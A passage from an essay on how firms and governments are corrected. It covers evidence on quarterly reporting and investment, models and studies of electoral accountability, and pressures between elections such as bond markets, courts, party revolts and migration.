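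In the April 2017 version of the study, Kraft and colleagues paired 545 companies that had been forced to report more often with companies of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly. They compared how investment changed in each group over the five years before and after the switch. Capital spending at the companies that switched fell by 1.9% of total assets relative to the others. Companies in the wider sample spent an average of about 8.6% of their assets a year, so this was a cut of more than a fifth. The cut lasted at least five years.

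The fall in investment looks much more like managers giving up worthwhile projects than like managers wasting less money. If the new reports had curbed waste, companies should have produced as much as before with fewer assets. Instead, sales growth slowed, and sales and profits fell relative to assets. The cuts also came mainly in industries where investment takes a long time to pay off, and companies did not cut short-term assets such as inventories.

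The companies that switched had been investing more than their counterparts beforehand, so part of the fall could have been a return to normal. Kraft and colleagues partly address this with a second set of pairs, also matched on earlier investment, where the fall was still 1.8%.

It is less clear how well the result applies today, because the companies were small, with median assets of about $25 million, and investors then had few other sources of information. The estimate also combines companies that moved from annual to half-yearly reports with companies that moved to quarterly ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from half-yearly to quarterly reports.

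Kraft and colleagues recount that Butler and colleagues (2007), studying the same period, found little evidence that share prices reflected accounting information sooner once companies had to report quarterly. Fu and colleagues (2012), who also studied the period, found that companies could raise money more cheaply, so investors seemed to value the extra reports.

### Why the British evidence looks different

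From 2007, under a European directive, listed companies in the United Kingdom had to publish a statement around the first and third quarters, in addition to their half-yearly and annual reports. The UK dropped the rule in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy and colleagues (2016) studied the rule's introduction with a method similar to the American one and found no fall in investment.

The two results can be reconciled because the British rule required only a description of how the business was doing, and 94% of the companies that had to comply published no quarterly sales or earnings figures. In Stein's model, the pressure on managers comes from short-term profit figures, which most British companies did not have to reveal. A manager who can write that trading is in line with expectations has little reason to cancel a factory upgrade. What happened to investment after 2014 is therefore weak evidence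 about what would happen if American companies stopped publishing full quarterly accounts.

Even these statements may have had some effect. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2016) found that after the European rule took effect, companies adjusted their real operations more to meet quarterly targets. A company might, for example, postpone buying laboratory equipment until the next quarter. This is usually less costly than giving up a long-term project, and it could happen without total investment falling.

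The American study is the better guide to the effect of publishing actual figures, but it covers companies from more than half a century ago. It gives good reason to think that publishing figures frequently can discourage long-term investment, but it is a much poorer basis for estimating the size of that effect today.

### The American move towards half-yearly reports

In a social media post in September 2025, President Trump called for a switch to half-yearly reporting, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each company choose each year whether to file three quarterly reports or one half-yearly report, in addition to its annual report. It accepted comments until 6 July.

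The SEC still listed this as a proposal at the end of July, and it appears not to have adopted the rule by late November. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the SEC to finalize its pending proposals on public companies in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 23 November 2026).

The SEC's main argument is that no single frequency suits every company. A biotechnology company with no revenue, for instance, may have little to report between clinical trials. Fewer reports would also save money and managers' time, and might encourage more companies to list their shares. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, the SEC expects a company that switches to save about $198,000 a year, and all such companies together $394 million. That implies about 2,000 companies, although the SEC says it can't predict how many will switch. The figures leave out indirect costs, such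 as a higher cost of raising money.

The SEC is cautious about the claim that half-yearly reports would make managers think further ahead. It doubts that the change would much affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and suggests that executive pay and the earnings forecasts companies give investors may matter more.

Many investors oppose the SEC's proposal. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, endowments and others with about $5.2 trillion in assets, objects to it in *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). Almazora reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) that three bodies representing investment professionals warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. SBAI, a standards body for hedge funds and similar investors, argues that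 frequent reports help people spot misconduct and emerging risks.

The SEC concedes in its own analysis that if companies reported semiannually, poor decisions could grow into bigger problems before investors react, and accountants who review the books less often might find errors later. Companies could still announce first- and third-quarter results voluntarily, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* points out, but an accountant would not have to review those figures.

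When companies can choose how often to report, managers with bad news to hide have the most to gain from reporting less often. Investors might pay less for the shares of any company that switches, which would discourage some managers from switching. But investors would need some way to distinguish companies that switch to save $198,000 from those that switch to delay disclosing losses for another three months.

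## How elections correct governments

Voters may learn of a government's mistakes as quickly as investors learn of a company's, but they usually have to wait for an election to remove the government. Many then vote for or against it based on how things went while it held office, which is called retrospective voting.

In his 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist James Fearon calls one person accountable to another if the first is obliged to act for the second, and the second can reward or punish the first. By this definition, chief executives are accountable to boards much as politicians are to voters. But voters are numerous and want different things, so they can't give instructions as easily as a board can.

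### Elections as a threat

Elections might correct governments by making politicians afraid of losing office. The economist Robert Barro built an early model of this in 1973. As Ferejohn (1986) describes the model in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, voters see exactly what a politician does and can therefore demand so much effort that the politician only just prefers staying in office to leaving.

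In Barro's model, the threat of losing re-election fails to restrain politicians if everyone knows which term will be their last. Nothing restrains a politician in that term, so voters won't re-elect them to it. The previous term then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first. Barro suggested that parties could prevent this by promising a later appointment to politicians who behave well in their final term. Ferejohn avoided the problem by treating the competitors as parties, which have no known last term.

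Voters in Ferejohn's model are also less well informed. They see how well off they are, but can't tell how much of that is due to the government's effort and how much to circumstances. They can only set a target for how well off they should be and re-elect the government if they reach it.

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and the result equals the government's effort multiplied by 3 in good times and by 2 in bad times. The government knows which it faces and will make up to 10 units of effort to win another term. If the target for reelection would take more effort than that, it makes none.

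| Voters' target | Effort in bad times | Effort in good times | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A target of 20 is the best of these targets. If voters ask for less, the government makes less effort. If they ask for more, it sometimes gives up and uses its remaining time in office for its own purposes. Even with a target of 20, it works less hard in good times, because voters mistake good luck for effort.

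At the best target in this example, the government wins every election. A low removal rate can therefore mean that the threat of removal is working, just as a lack of hostile bids may mean that managers fear them. But the government also wins every election at a target of 10, so the removal rate doesn't show whether voters are asking for enough.

Gieczewski and Li (2023) show that voters get more effort from officeholders early on by making their targets more lenient over time. This is presumably because the prospect of easier targets later makes the first re-election more valuable. Their paper is a comment on an article by Ferejohn, who mistakenly thought that voters should keep the same target from term to term.

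Voters have much less control over a government when they disagree about what they want. Suppose a country has three regions of equal size, each of which supports the government only if it receives enough money, and the government needs the support of two. The region left out can offer its support for slightly less than the others demand. Another region then has to lower its demand, and the government ends up giving very little to any of them. Ferejohn concludes that voters can avoid this only by judging the government on a shared measure, such as the state of the national economy, instead of on what each group received.

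### Elections as a choice

All the politicians in Ferejohn's model are alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to vote out an incumbent who performs badly. Fearon emphasises that real candidates differ in ability and honesty, and that voters may use elections mainly to choose better ones. This gives voters a reason not to punish an incumbent's poor performance if they think the challenger would be worse.

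Suppose an able government neglects its work and achieves a result of 40 when it could have achieved 60. Voters expect 50 from it in the next term and 45 from an untested opposition. If they care only about the next term, they will re-elect it. The government can predict this, so it has little to fear from neglecting its work. Voters could remove it anyway to warn its successors, but they would have to accept a worse government.

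The conflict disappears if voters are mainly looking for politicians who work hard without being threatened. Neglect is then a sign that a government is the wrong kind, so voters can remove it both to punish it and to look for a better one. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models an electorate of this sort, in which some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists who may not. In the model, good results are always attainable in the long run. Where incentives are too weak to discipline the opportunists fully, voters can still get good results by replacing them until they find someone good.

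The long run could take many years, though. If one candidate in five is good and voters remove every opportunist after one four-year term, they will go through an average of four opportunists over 16 years before electing a good candidate.

Voters can also try to choose policies instead of people, by electing the party whose promises they prefer. *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) explains why a government that keeps its promises may still serve voters badly. A new government may discover that its predecessor hid the poor state of the public finances, so the policy it promised no longer makes sense. It may then be right to change its policy, as the French Socialists perhaps were in 1983. But its explanation will sound like an excuse, and because voters can't see what the government has seen, some will punish a sensible change and others will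 forgive a bad one.

Fear of voters can itself cause errors. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, argue that officials who face re-election may do what is popular even when they know it is wrong, and may neglect the welfare of minorities. They weigh these harms against the benefits of disciplining and screening officials, and ask when a decision is better left to a judge who doesn't face election. Managers who must report quarterly face similar pressure to please people who know less than they do.

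### The average wait for a change of government

Suppose a country holds an election every four years, the government has an even chance of losing each one, and nothing else can remove it. If the government makes an error on a random date, the next election is on average two years away. Half of governments lose it, a quarter survive it and lose the following one, an eighth lose the third, and so on. The average wait is therefore

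½ × 2 + ¼ × 6 + ⅛ × 10 + … = 6 years.

More generally, if elections are *T* years apart and the government loses each with probability *p*, the average wait is *T*(1/*p* − ½).

How long a government stays in office after an error varies widely around the average. A government may lose office almost immediately if it errs a month before an election, but it has nearly a full term left if it errs a month after one. A quarter of governments are still in office eight years after the error.

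Large companies change their leaders about as often as governments do. Strategy& found that 17.5% of them changed chief executive in 2018, and at that rate the average wait for a new one is about 5.7 years. But most of those changes were not forced, and the board that chose the old chief executive usually chooses the new one too. An election defeat brings in people who have spent years criticising the old government's decisions and have less reason to defend them.

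Voters also take an average of six years to remove a government that has made no error. If an error raises the chance of defeat at each election from 50% to 60%, the average falls to four years and eight months, so voters' reaction to the error brings the government's removal forward by only 16 months. Whether voters can tell good governments from bad ones matters at least as much as the infrequency of elections, which Demsetz and others criticize.

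### What happens after close elections

To find out whether changing the government helps, researchers have to separate the effect of the change from its causes. Governments often lose when the economy is doing badly, and a bad economy may recover or get worse no matter who governs. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) dealt with this by studying close elections. When the government and its main challenger are almost level, chance can decide the winner, so countries where the government barely lost should otherwise resemble countries where it barely won.

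The study covered national elections around the world from 1946 to 2018 and identified a governing party or candidate in 2,488 of them, 671 presidential and 1,817 parliamentary. It counted a government as defeated if it failed to win the most votes in a presidential election or if the largest party in parliament lost first place. For each election, it compared the country's average performance over the next four years with its performance in the year before the vote. It then estimated how much this change jumped at the point where the challenger overtook the government. For the overall index of performance, the estimate used about 860 elections with margins of up to 14.4 percentage points.

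The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, where positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Effect of defeating the government | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.28 | Yes |
| Economic index | 0.27 | Yes |
| Lower inflation | 0.43 | Yes |
| More trade | 0.25 | Yes |
| Lower unemployment | 0.22 | No |
| Growth in GDP per person | 0.04 | No |
| Human development | 0.20 | No |
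| Quality of democracy | 0.19 | Yes |

An improvement of 0.28 standard deviations would move a typical country from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile. That is a large benefit from one election, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Much of the improvement in the economic index comes from inflation and trade. More trade isn't always a sign of better government, and the effect on trade was smaller when Marx and colleagues used other sources of data. Economic growth seems to have barely increased.

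Defeating the government helped most where inflation or unemployment had been high. In countries where inflation had been above the median before the election, a defeat reduced it by 0.92 standard deviations, but it made almost no difference where inflation had been low. A defeat reduced unemployment by 0.71 standard deviations where it had been high and by 0.04 where it had been low. This is the strongest evidence that elections correct errors, because disruption alone would not be expected to help mainly where the economy had been doing badly.

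The benefits were small at first and grew until about the third year. So if an error lasts six years until a new government takes office, it may do harm for several more years after that.

Marx and colleagues found little sign that the winning challengers were more capable than the governments that narrowly survived. They couldn't observe ability directly, so they looked at how each winner did at the next election, after allowing for conditions in the country. Perceived corruption fell after a change of government, and the gap widened over the term. New leaders may try harder because voters have not yet made up their minds about them. If so, elections work more by giving leaders incentives, as Barro and Ferejohn thought, than by finding better people.

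A government that barely survives an election might be unusually bad, in which case replacing it would help more than replacing an average one. Marx and colleagues estimate that the benefit of replacement is still 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations across elections the challenger won by up to 10 points. That estimate relies on stronger assumptions than the one for near-ties and provides little evidence about landslides.

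Only 59% of all the elections took place in democracies, but 84% of those decided by less than 5 points did. The benefit was about 0.33 standard deviations where courts and legislatures placed weak limits on the government and 0.15 where the limits were strong. This difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that elections would matter more where little else restrains a government.

### How well voters aim

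Voters may still remove the wrong governments. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing American states tended to re-elect their governors when the world price of oil rose and remove them when it fell, although governors have no control over that price. Boards dismiss chief executives for bad luck in much the same way.

Voters also reward governments more for repairing damage than for preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties. Relief spending after a disaster won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparation did not, though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to spend on relief rather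 than preparation. Voters respond this way partly because they can see a relief payment but not the damage that a flood barrier prevented. Investors also can't see the accidents that a company's safety spending prevented.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reach a much bleaker conclusion in their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, arguing that voters punish governments for almost any kind of suffering, including that caused by droughts and floods. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which hurt the tourist trade. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November as a result.

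Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) tested this claim using data on presidential elections from 1872 to 2012 and fatal shark attacks throughout the country. They found little evidence that the attacks influenced votes, and showed that the New Jersey result depends heavily on which places one compares. Achen and Bartels have defended their analysis, but a result from one state in one election is weak evidence for a general theory.

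The evidence about other natural disasters is more favourable to voters than Achen and Bartels suggest. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted much more strongly to how those officials responded to the damage. A president who refused a governor's request for help lost votes, while the governor gained some for having asked.

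Achen and Bartels make a stronger case that voters have short memories. They find that American voters respond to income growth in the months before a presidential election and largely ignore the rest of the term. A government could then make a serious error in its first year and escape punishment if the economy recovered in time. Douglas Hibbs disagrees, and estimates that the weight voters give to economic growth falls by only about 5% for each quarter further back. By his estimate, growth at the start of a four-year term still counts for almost half as much as growth at the end.

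Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014) offer a more hopeful explanation for voters' short memories. People in their experiments wanted to judge a president on the whole term but used the final year because those figures were easier to find and understand. They relied much less on the final year when given a simple measure of growth over the whole term. Better reporting might therefore correct some of this error, though it is less likely to stop voters from wanting to punish politicians for droughts.

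Voters also appear to allow for conditions outside their country. In *Benchmarking across Borders* (2012), Mark Kayser and Michael Peress found that governments' votes depended more on how their economies performed relative to other countries' than on rises or falls that all economies shared. They suggest that voters needn't look up foreign growth rates, because newspapers describe the economy more gloomily when it lags behind others. A government whose economy shrinks by 1% while its neighbours' economies shrink by 4% might therefore escape much of the blame.

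Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville (2021) questioned this result. If voters compare countries, a government should lose votes when growth rises abroad but stays the same at home. Arel-Bundock and his colleagues found only weak evidence of that. Kayser and Peress stood by their conclusion. Voters probably make some allowance for luck, as boards do, but nobody has shown convincingly that either group does it much better than the other.

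Voters who remove a government over the price of oil may be treating it unfairly without making the country worse off, if replacements usually perform better anyway. Marx and colleagues looked separately at elections in which oil prices had moved against the government, for example by rising in a country that imports oil. Many of those governments were in trouble through no fault of their own. Replacing them still seemed to improve performance by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations, somewhat less than in the full sample.

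Voters' mistakes can improve politicians' behaviour. People tend to explain what others do by their character more than by their circumstances. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017) point out in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth* that if voters credit good behaviour to a politician's character, even a selfish politician has a strong reason to behave well, but voters then choose worse leaders. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) argues more generally that politicians change their behaviour when voters become better informed or more rational, and that the change can leave voters worse off in some respects. Evidence that voters make mistakes therefore can't show, on its own, how badly elections work.

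### New governments and old policies

A new government often keeps the old government's policies. In Boaz's example, Congress introduced federal control of airline prices in 1938 and did not vote to end it until 1978, although American voters changed the president's party four times in between.

Marx and colleagues found fairly weak evidence that changes of government led to somewhat larger changes in taxes, spending and debt, with an estimated effect of 0.21 standard deviations on the overall size of the change. The changes went in no consistent direction, which could be because different countries needed different corrections or because new governments liked to do something new.

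Individual policies can last much longer than governments. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that had passed or failed in American state referendums since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The 40% includes policies that states adopted after first rejecting them.

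The gap of about 40 percentage points matters more than the 80%, since a good policy ought to last. Voters were almost evenly divided on both groups of policies at the start. If states had regularly reviewed their policies and kept only those that people still wanted, the two groups should have grown more alike over the century. Instead, a few votes cast generations ago often still decide whether a state has a policy. Freitas-Groff thinks this happens mainly because people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted just as long as the others, so the laws that last aren't only trivial ones that nobody bothers to repeal.

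Supporters of a rejected measure sometimes get another chance. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied local votes on conserving land. Places where a measure had just failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums than places where one had just passed. Freitas-Groff's smaller set of cases from Congress also suggests that rejected bills often return and pass in a weaker form. A failure to act is therefore easier to correct than a bad law, because people still campaign for a rejected measure, while opponents of an existing law may have stopped campaigning.

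The closure of a government agency is the nearest political equivalent to the closure of a firm, and it is more common than many people assume. In a 1976 study, Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies he identified as existing in 1923 still existed in 1973, so about 0.3% disappeared each year. That is still lower than the bankruptcy rate of about 1% among the manufacturers in Bloom and Van Reenen's study.

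David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62% of federal agencies created from 1946 onwards no longer existed by 1997. The studies' samples help explain the difference. Kaufman started with agencies that had already lasted until 1923, mostly inside established departments, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation and so included many that closed early, as firms often do.

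Lewis found that agencies were more likely to close when their political opponents came to power. Elections therefore affect agencies as well as ministers. But a president may close an effective agency because the other party created it, and Lewis's figures don't separate those closures from deserved ones. A closed agency's work may also continue elsewhere under another name.

### Is political competition as efficient as a market?

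In a 1989 article, *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, the economist Donald Wittman argued that political competition works about as well as competition between firms. He observed that nearly every argument that democracy fails assumes that voters are very foolish, that politicians face little competition, or that political bargains are extremely hard to make. Economists would want strong evidence for the same assumptions in a theory about markets.

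Wittman also thought politics has its own versions of the arrangements that make markets work. Voters rely on party labels much as shoppers rely on brand names instead of testing every product. A party wants to protect its name, so it has a reason to restrain members who are about to retire. Voters don't have to investigate the government themselves, because the opposition can win office by exposing the government's mistakes.

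Subsidies to small groups are a hard case for the view that elections correct governments. Przeworski and colleagues cite the American sugar industry, which in the 1990s gained about $1.5 billion a year from government support at a cost of $5.75 to each person. Learning about the policy would take a voter more than $5.75 worth of time, while the industry had a strong reason to follow it closely. The 61 senators who supported a sugar subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political fund, compared with $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it. These figures don't prove that the industry bought votes, because it may have given money to senators who already agreed with it.

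Wittman would answer that a rival candidate could win votes by attacking the subsidy. Przeworski and colleagues accept that the opposition has a reason to publicise such policies at no cost to voters. But a candidate who attacks the subsidy gains very little from each voter and makes an enemy of the industry. An error that costs each voter very little can therefore survive many elections, much as small errors by managers survive because no raider could profit from correcting them.

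Bryan Caplan makes a more fundamental reply in *Blame the Principals*. He agrees with much of Wittman's case and says that voters could largely solve the problem of controlling politicians. He blames the voters instead, arguing that they are irrational both in their beliefs about which policies work and in how they discipline politicians.

The argument depends on whether voters' errors cancel out. Suppose that 80 of 100 voters know nothing and choose at random, while 16 of the other 20 choose the better candidate. The uninformed voters split 40 to 40, and the better candidate wins by 56 to 44. Now suppose that the uninformed voters share a mistaken belief that makes 48 of them prefer the worse candidate. The better candidate gets 32 of their votes and loses by 48 to 52. A fairly small shared bias can outweigh the informed voters. Competition between the parties makes the problem worse, because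 both will adopt the mistaken belief to win.

Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that such beliefs survive because the individual voter loses almost nothing by holding them. Someone who wrongly believes that a cheap car is reliable will pay for the repairs, but someone who wrongly believes that a tariff will make the country richer can vote for it without ending up worse off, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. This is the best reply to Wittman, because it holds even if politicians compete fiercely and do exactly what voters ask. It is weaker as a defence of markets when a customer's mistake harms other people, since the customer doesn't bear that harm either.

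The close-election results suggest that elections can be useful even if, as Caplan replies, voters are wrong about economics. Those voters can still notice that prices are rising too fast, and the governments they elect when this happens seem to bring inflation down.

In *Democracy as a competitive discovery process*, published online in 2025, Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis criticised both sides for comparing one imperfect system with an ideal version of the other. Most political systems have a few large parties, and many markets have a few large firms. Two parties can dominate a country's politics as Apple and Android dominate phone software, but each still has to respond when its supporters or customers begin to leave. Firms learn what people want from prices, sales and reviews, while politicians learn it from opinion polls, election results and messages from constituents. Cowen and colleagues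 think even this limited competition makes parties and firms more responsive.

A government can read polls every week and change an unpopular policy before the election, so voters can influence it more often than once every four years. Elections are least likely to help when both large parties support a mistaken policy. Voters can then remove one government after another without correcting the policy, just as customers can't avoid a fault that every phone has by switching brands.

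## What corrects governments between elections

Governments borrow from lenders, lose cases in court, depend on members of their own party, and lose residents and companies to other places. Any of these pressures can act well before voters, who take an average of six years to remove a government that has an even chance of losing each election, if elections are held every four years. People who claim that firms face faster correction usually count customers, rivals, lenders, raiders and boards as pressures on firms, but count only elections as a pressure on governments.

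### Lenders and the British mini-budget

Most governments spend more than they collect in taxes and borrow the difference by selling bonds. Suppose a bond pays £4 a year forever. If investors will pay £100 for it, it yields 4%. If they start to worry about inflation or whether they will be repaid, and will pay only £80, it yields 5%, and nobody will buy a new bond that yields less. The government pays no more on its old bonds, but each £100 billion it borrows from then on costs an extra £1 billion a year. Banks base fixed mortgage rates on similar market rates, so voters soon feel the rise too.

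In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new British government, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them, according to Dunton (2022), in *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’*. He did not publish a forecast from the official budget forecaster alongside them.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces the mini-budget. The pound falls by about 4% against the dollar. Yields on long-term British government bonds, called gilts, rise by 0.3 percentage points. |
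| 26 September | The 30-year yield rises by another 0.5 points. |
| 27 September | The 30-year yield falls by 0.2 points in the morning, then rises by 0.67 points by the evening. |
| 28 September | The Bank of England says it will buy gilts until 14 October. The 30-year yield falls by more than a point. |
| 3 October | The government drops its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. |
| 14 October | Truss dismisses Kwarteng and lets a planned rise in corporation tax go ahead. |
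| 17 October | The new finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, drops nearly all the other tax cuts that are not yet going through Parliament. |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation. |

The government abandoned most of the policy after 24 days, less than a third of the time Coca-Cola took to bring back its old formula. Truss announced her resignation three days later.

The market figures come from a letter to a parliamentary committee by Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who also explained why yields rose so sharply. Many pension schemes had put money into funds that borrowed to buy gilts. In a simplified version of his example, a fund owns £100 million of gilts and owes £50 million, so it has £50 million of its own. If gilt prices fall by 30%, that drops to £20 million. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, the fund must sell £30 million of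 them or ask the pension schemes for £15 million in cash. Many small schemes could not find the cash in time. Fund managers' warnings to the Bank implied forced sales of at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and forced more sales.

The rise in yields was a poor measure of how bad the tax cuts were. Long-term yields had already risen by about 0.2 points on 22 September, before Kwarteng spoke. On 28 September the 30-year yield fell by more than a point, although the government had not yet reversed any of the tax cuts, so forced selling must have caused much of the earlier rise. The same tax cuts might have met a milder and slower reaction in a country whose pension funds had borrowed less.

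The Bank also gave the government some relief by buying gilts, and it expanded its support on 10 and 11 October, as Cunliffe told the committee in a second letter. But the Bank had set an end date for the purchases, which may have added to the pressure on ministers to act by then.

### The tariff pause of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. Share prices fell sharply. Worried investors at first bought American government bonds (Treasuries), as they usually do, and yields fell. Within days yields were rising. PolitiFact's *What is the bond market and why is it so important* explains that this alarmed people because yields normally fall when investors expect a downturn, so the rise suggested that investors no longer saw Treasuries as safe.

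On 9 April, a week after the announcement, Trump suspended the country-specific rates for 90 days. But he kept the 10% tariff, and the same day he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods to 125%.

The evidence that bond yields caused the pause is good but circumstantial. The Daily Herald reported that Trump told reporters he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy" the night before. The economist Stein (2025) wrote two days later that there could be little doubt worries about bonds had driven the decision. Vontobel, an asset manager, points to the timing in its *Flash Fixed Income*, which says that when Trump acted, the main American share index was down by more than 11% but already above its low, while Treasuries were under the most strain.

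Trump also said that more than 75 countries had asked for talks, and his officials presented the tariff pause as a negotiating tactic. Meanwhile, business leaders were warning of a recession. A few days of price data aren't enough to separate these influences, but Trump had little reason to mention nervous bond investors if they hadn't influenced the decision.

### What the courts did about the same tariffs

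Trump had based the tariffs on a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, and two other small businesses sued in another court. Both courts ruled against the tariffs in late May 2025, about eight weeks after the April announcement. An appeals court agreed with the trade court in August. But the lower courts suspended their rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying the tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2026).

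The U.S. Supreme Court heard *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 5 November 2025 and decided it on 20 February 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the 1977 law authorises no tariffs. They reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress says so clearly when it lets a president impose tariffs. No earlier president had used the law to impose them.

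Bond investors got a partial pause in the tariffs in seven days. The courts took 324 days, but they ended every tariff that rested on the 1977 law, including the 10% rate that the pause had left in place. Appeals caused most of the delay. If the trade court had let its ruling take effect at once, the courts would have ended the tariffs in about two months, but the government would have lost tariff revenue during the appeals even if it had eventually won.

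Unlike bond investors, a court can also order a government to pay money back. The customs agency estimated that it had collected about $166 billion in unlawful tariffs from some 330,000 importers. It had refunded about $126 billion, including interest, by early October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight*. The trade court thought the Treasury might keep about $30 billion unless the court could order refunds for importers who had not sued. The government argues that the court can't, and its appeal was still pending in the autumn, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. Many of these importers are small businesses that can't afford to sue. Some importers who do get refunds had already passed the cost on to their customers, so the money may not reach the people who bore the loss.

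High tariffs continued after the ruling. Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10% tariff under a different law. In May the trade court ruled against that tariff too, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the tariff expired in July. Trump then imposed new tariffs on 60 economies under a third law, and by early October the trade court had heard a challenge but not decided it (Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, had suggested that other laws might allow most of the same tariffs.

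Voters got their first national chance to respond in the midterm elections of November 2026, 19 months after the tariff announcement, but those elections could not remove the president. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* that high living costs, which tariffs had come to symbolize, hurt the Republicans in the midterms.

### Dismissal by parliament or party

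In a parliamentary system, the legislature can dismiss the government by a vote of no confidence at almost any time. Such votes seldom succeed, because most governments have a majority. The British House of Commons last passed one in March 1979, by a single vote. The political scientist Laron Williams (2011) found that opposition parties can still gain support from no-confidence votes they lose, because the debate draws attention to the government's failures.

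Votes that remove a government do not always correct an error. The French parliament removed Michel Barnier in December 2024, after three months as prime minister, and François Bayrou in September 2025, after nine. Bond investors were worried about the budget deficit and wanted it reduced, but parliament removed both men over their attempts to do so.

A prime minister is more likely to lose office because their own party turns against them. Britain got its seventh prime minister in a decade in July 2026 (Mint's *Burnham in the hot seat*), and only one of the six changes followed a general election. Six changes in a decade is more than three times the rate at which large companies changed their chief executive in 2018. Keir Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June, days after Andy Burnham, a Labour rival, won a seat in Parliament (Invesco's *UK’s Keir Starmer resigns*). Labour made Burnham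 its leader on 17 July, less than a month later (Investment Week's *Friday Briefing* (2026)). Starmer did not have to call a general election for another three years.

Members of Parliament have a stronger motive to replace a poor leader than most company directors do. Directors who keep a poor chief executive risk some embarrassment, while members who keep an unpopular leader may lose their seats. Fear of the next election can therefore lead members to remove a leader years before it. But they are mostly responding to opinion polls, so they will share any mistakes voters make about who is to blame. The new leader may also change little. Before Burnham took office, his team promised to keep broadly to existing borrowing limits, to reassure investors.

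Presidents are much harder to remove than prime ministers. Congress can remove an American president only if the House of Representatives impeaches him and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, and the Senate has never convicted one. Lenders and courts matter more where the legislature can't easily remove the leader.

### Moving somewhere else

Residents can also leave. In a 1956 article, "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures", the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people choose a town much as shoppers choose a product, moving to the one whose mixture of taxes and services suits them best. A wasteful town loses residents and their taxes. Tiebout assumed that people know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, can move freely and don't need to live near a job. He also assumed that no town's policies affect its neighbours.

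The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in his 2020 book *Free to Move*, calls choosing a government by moving "voting with one's feet" and thinks it has an advantage over voting in elections. A family deciding where to live will get what it chooses, so it has more reason than a voter to study the options. Somin's best example is the migration of millions of Black Americans out of the South in the twentieth century. Many had little schooling and could not vote, but they learned that conditions were better elsewhere and left.

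Few people seem to move mainly because of policy. When the US Census Bureau asks Americans who have moved for their main reason, about two-fifths cite housing, about a quarter cite family, and a fifth or fewer cite work. The survey has no category for taxes or government, so it can't measure policy motives directly. It also counts some of them under housing or work, because building restrictions affect housing prices and business taxes affect where the jobs are.

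Studies of taxes provide more direct evidence. Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) used American tax records to follow people who earned at least $1 million a year. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population, and taxes explained only a small part of their moves. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) found a stronger response among scientists with many patents. When they could keep 1% more of their income in one state than in another, the net flow between the two states shifted by about 1.8%. But that is a percentage of a small annual flow, so a state with a bad tax policy would lose its scientists slowly.

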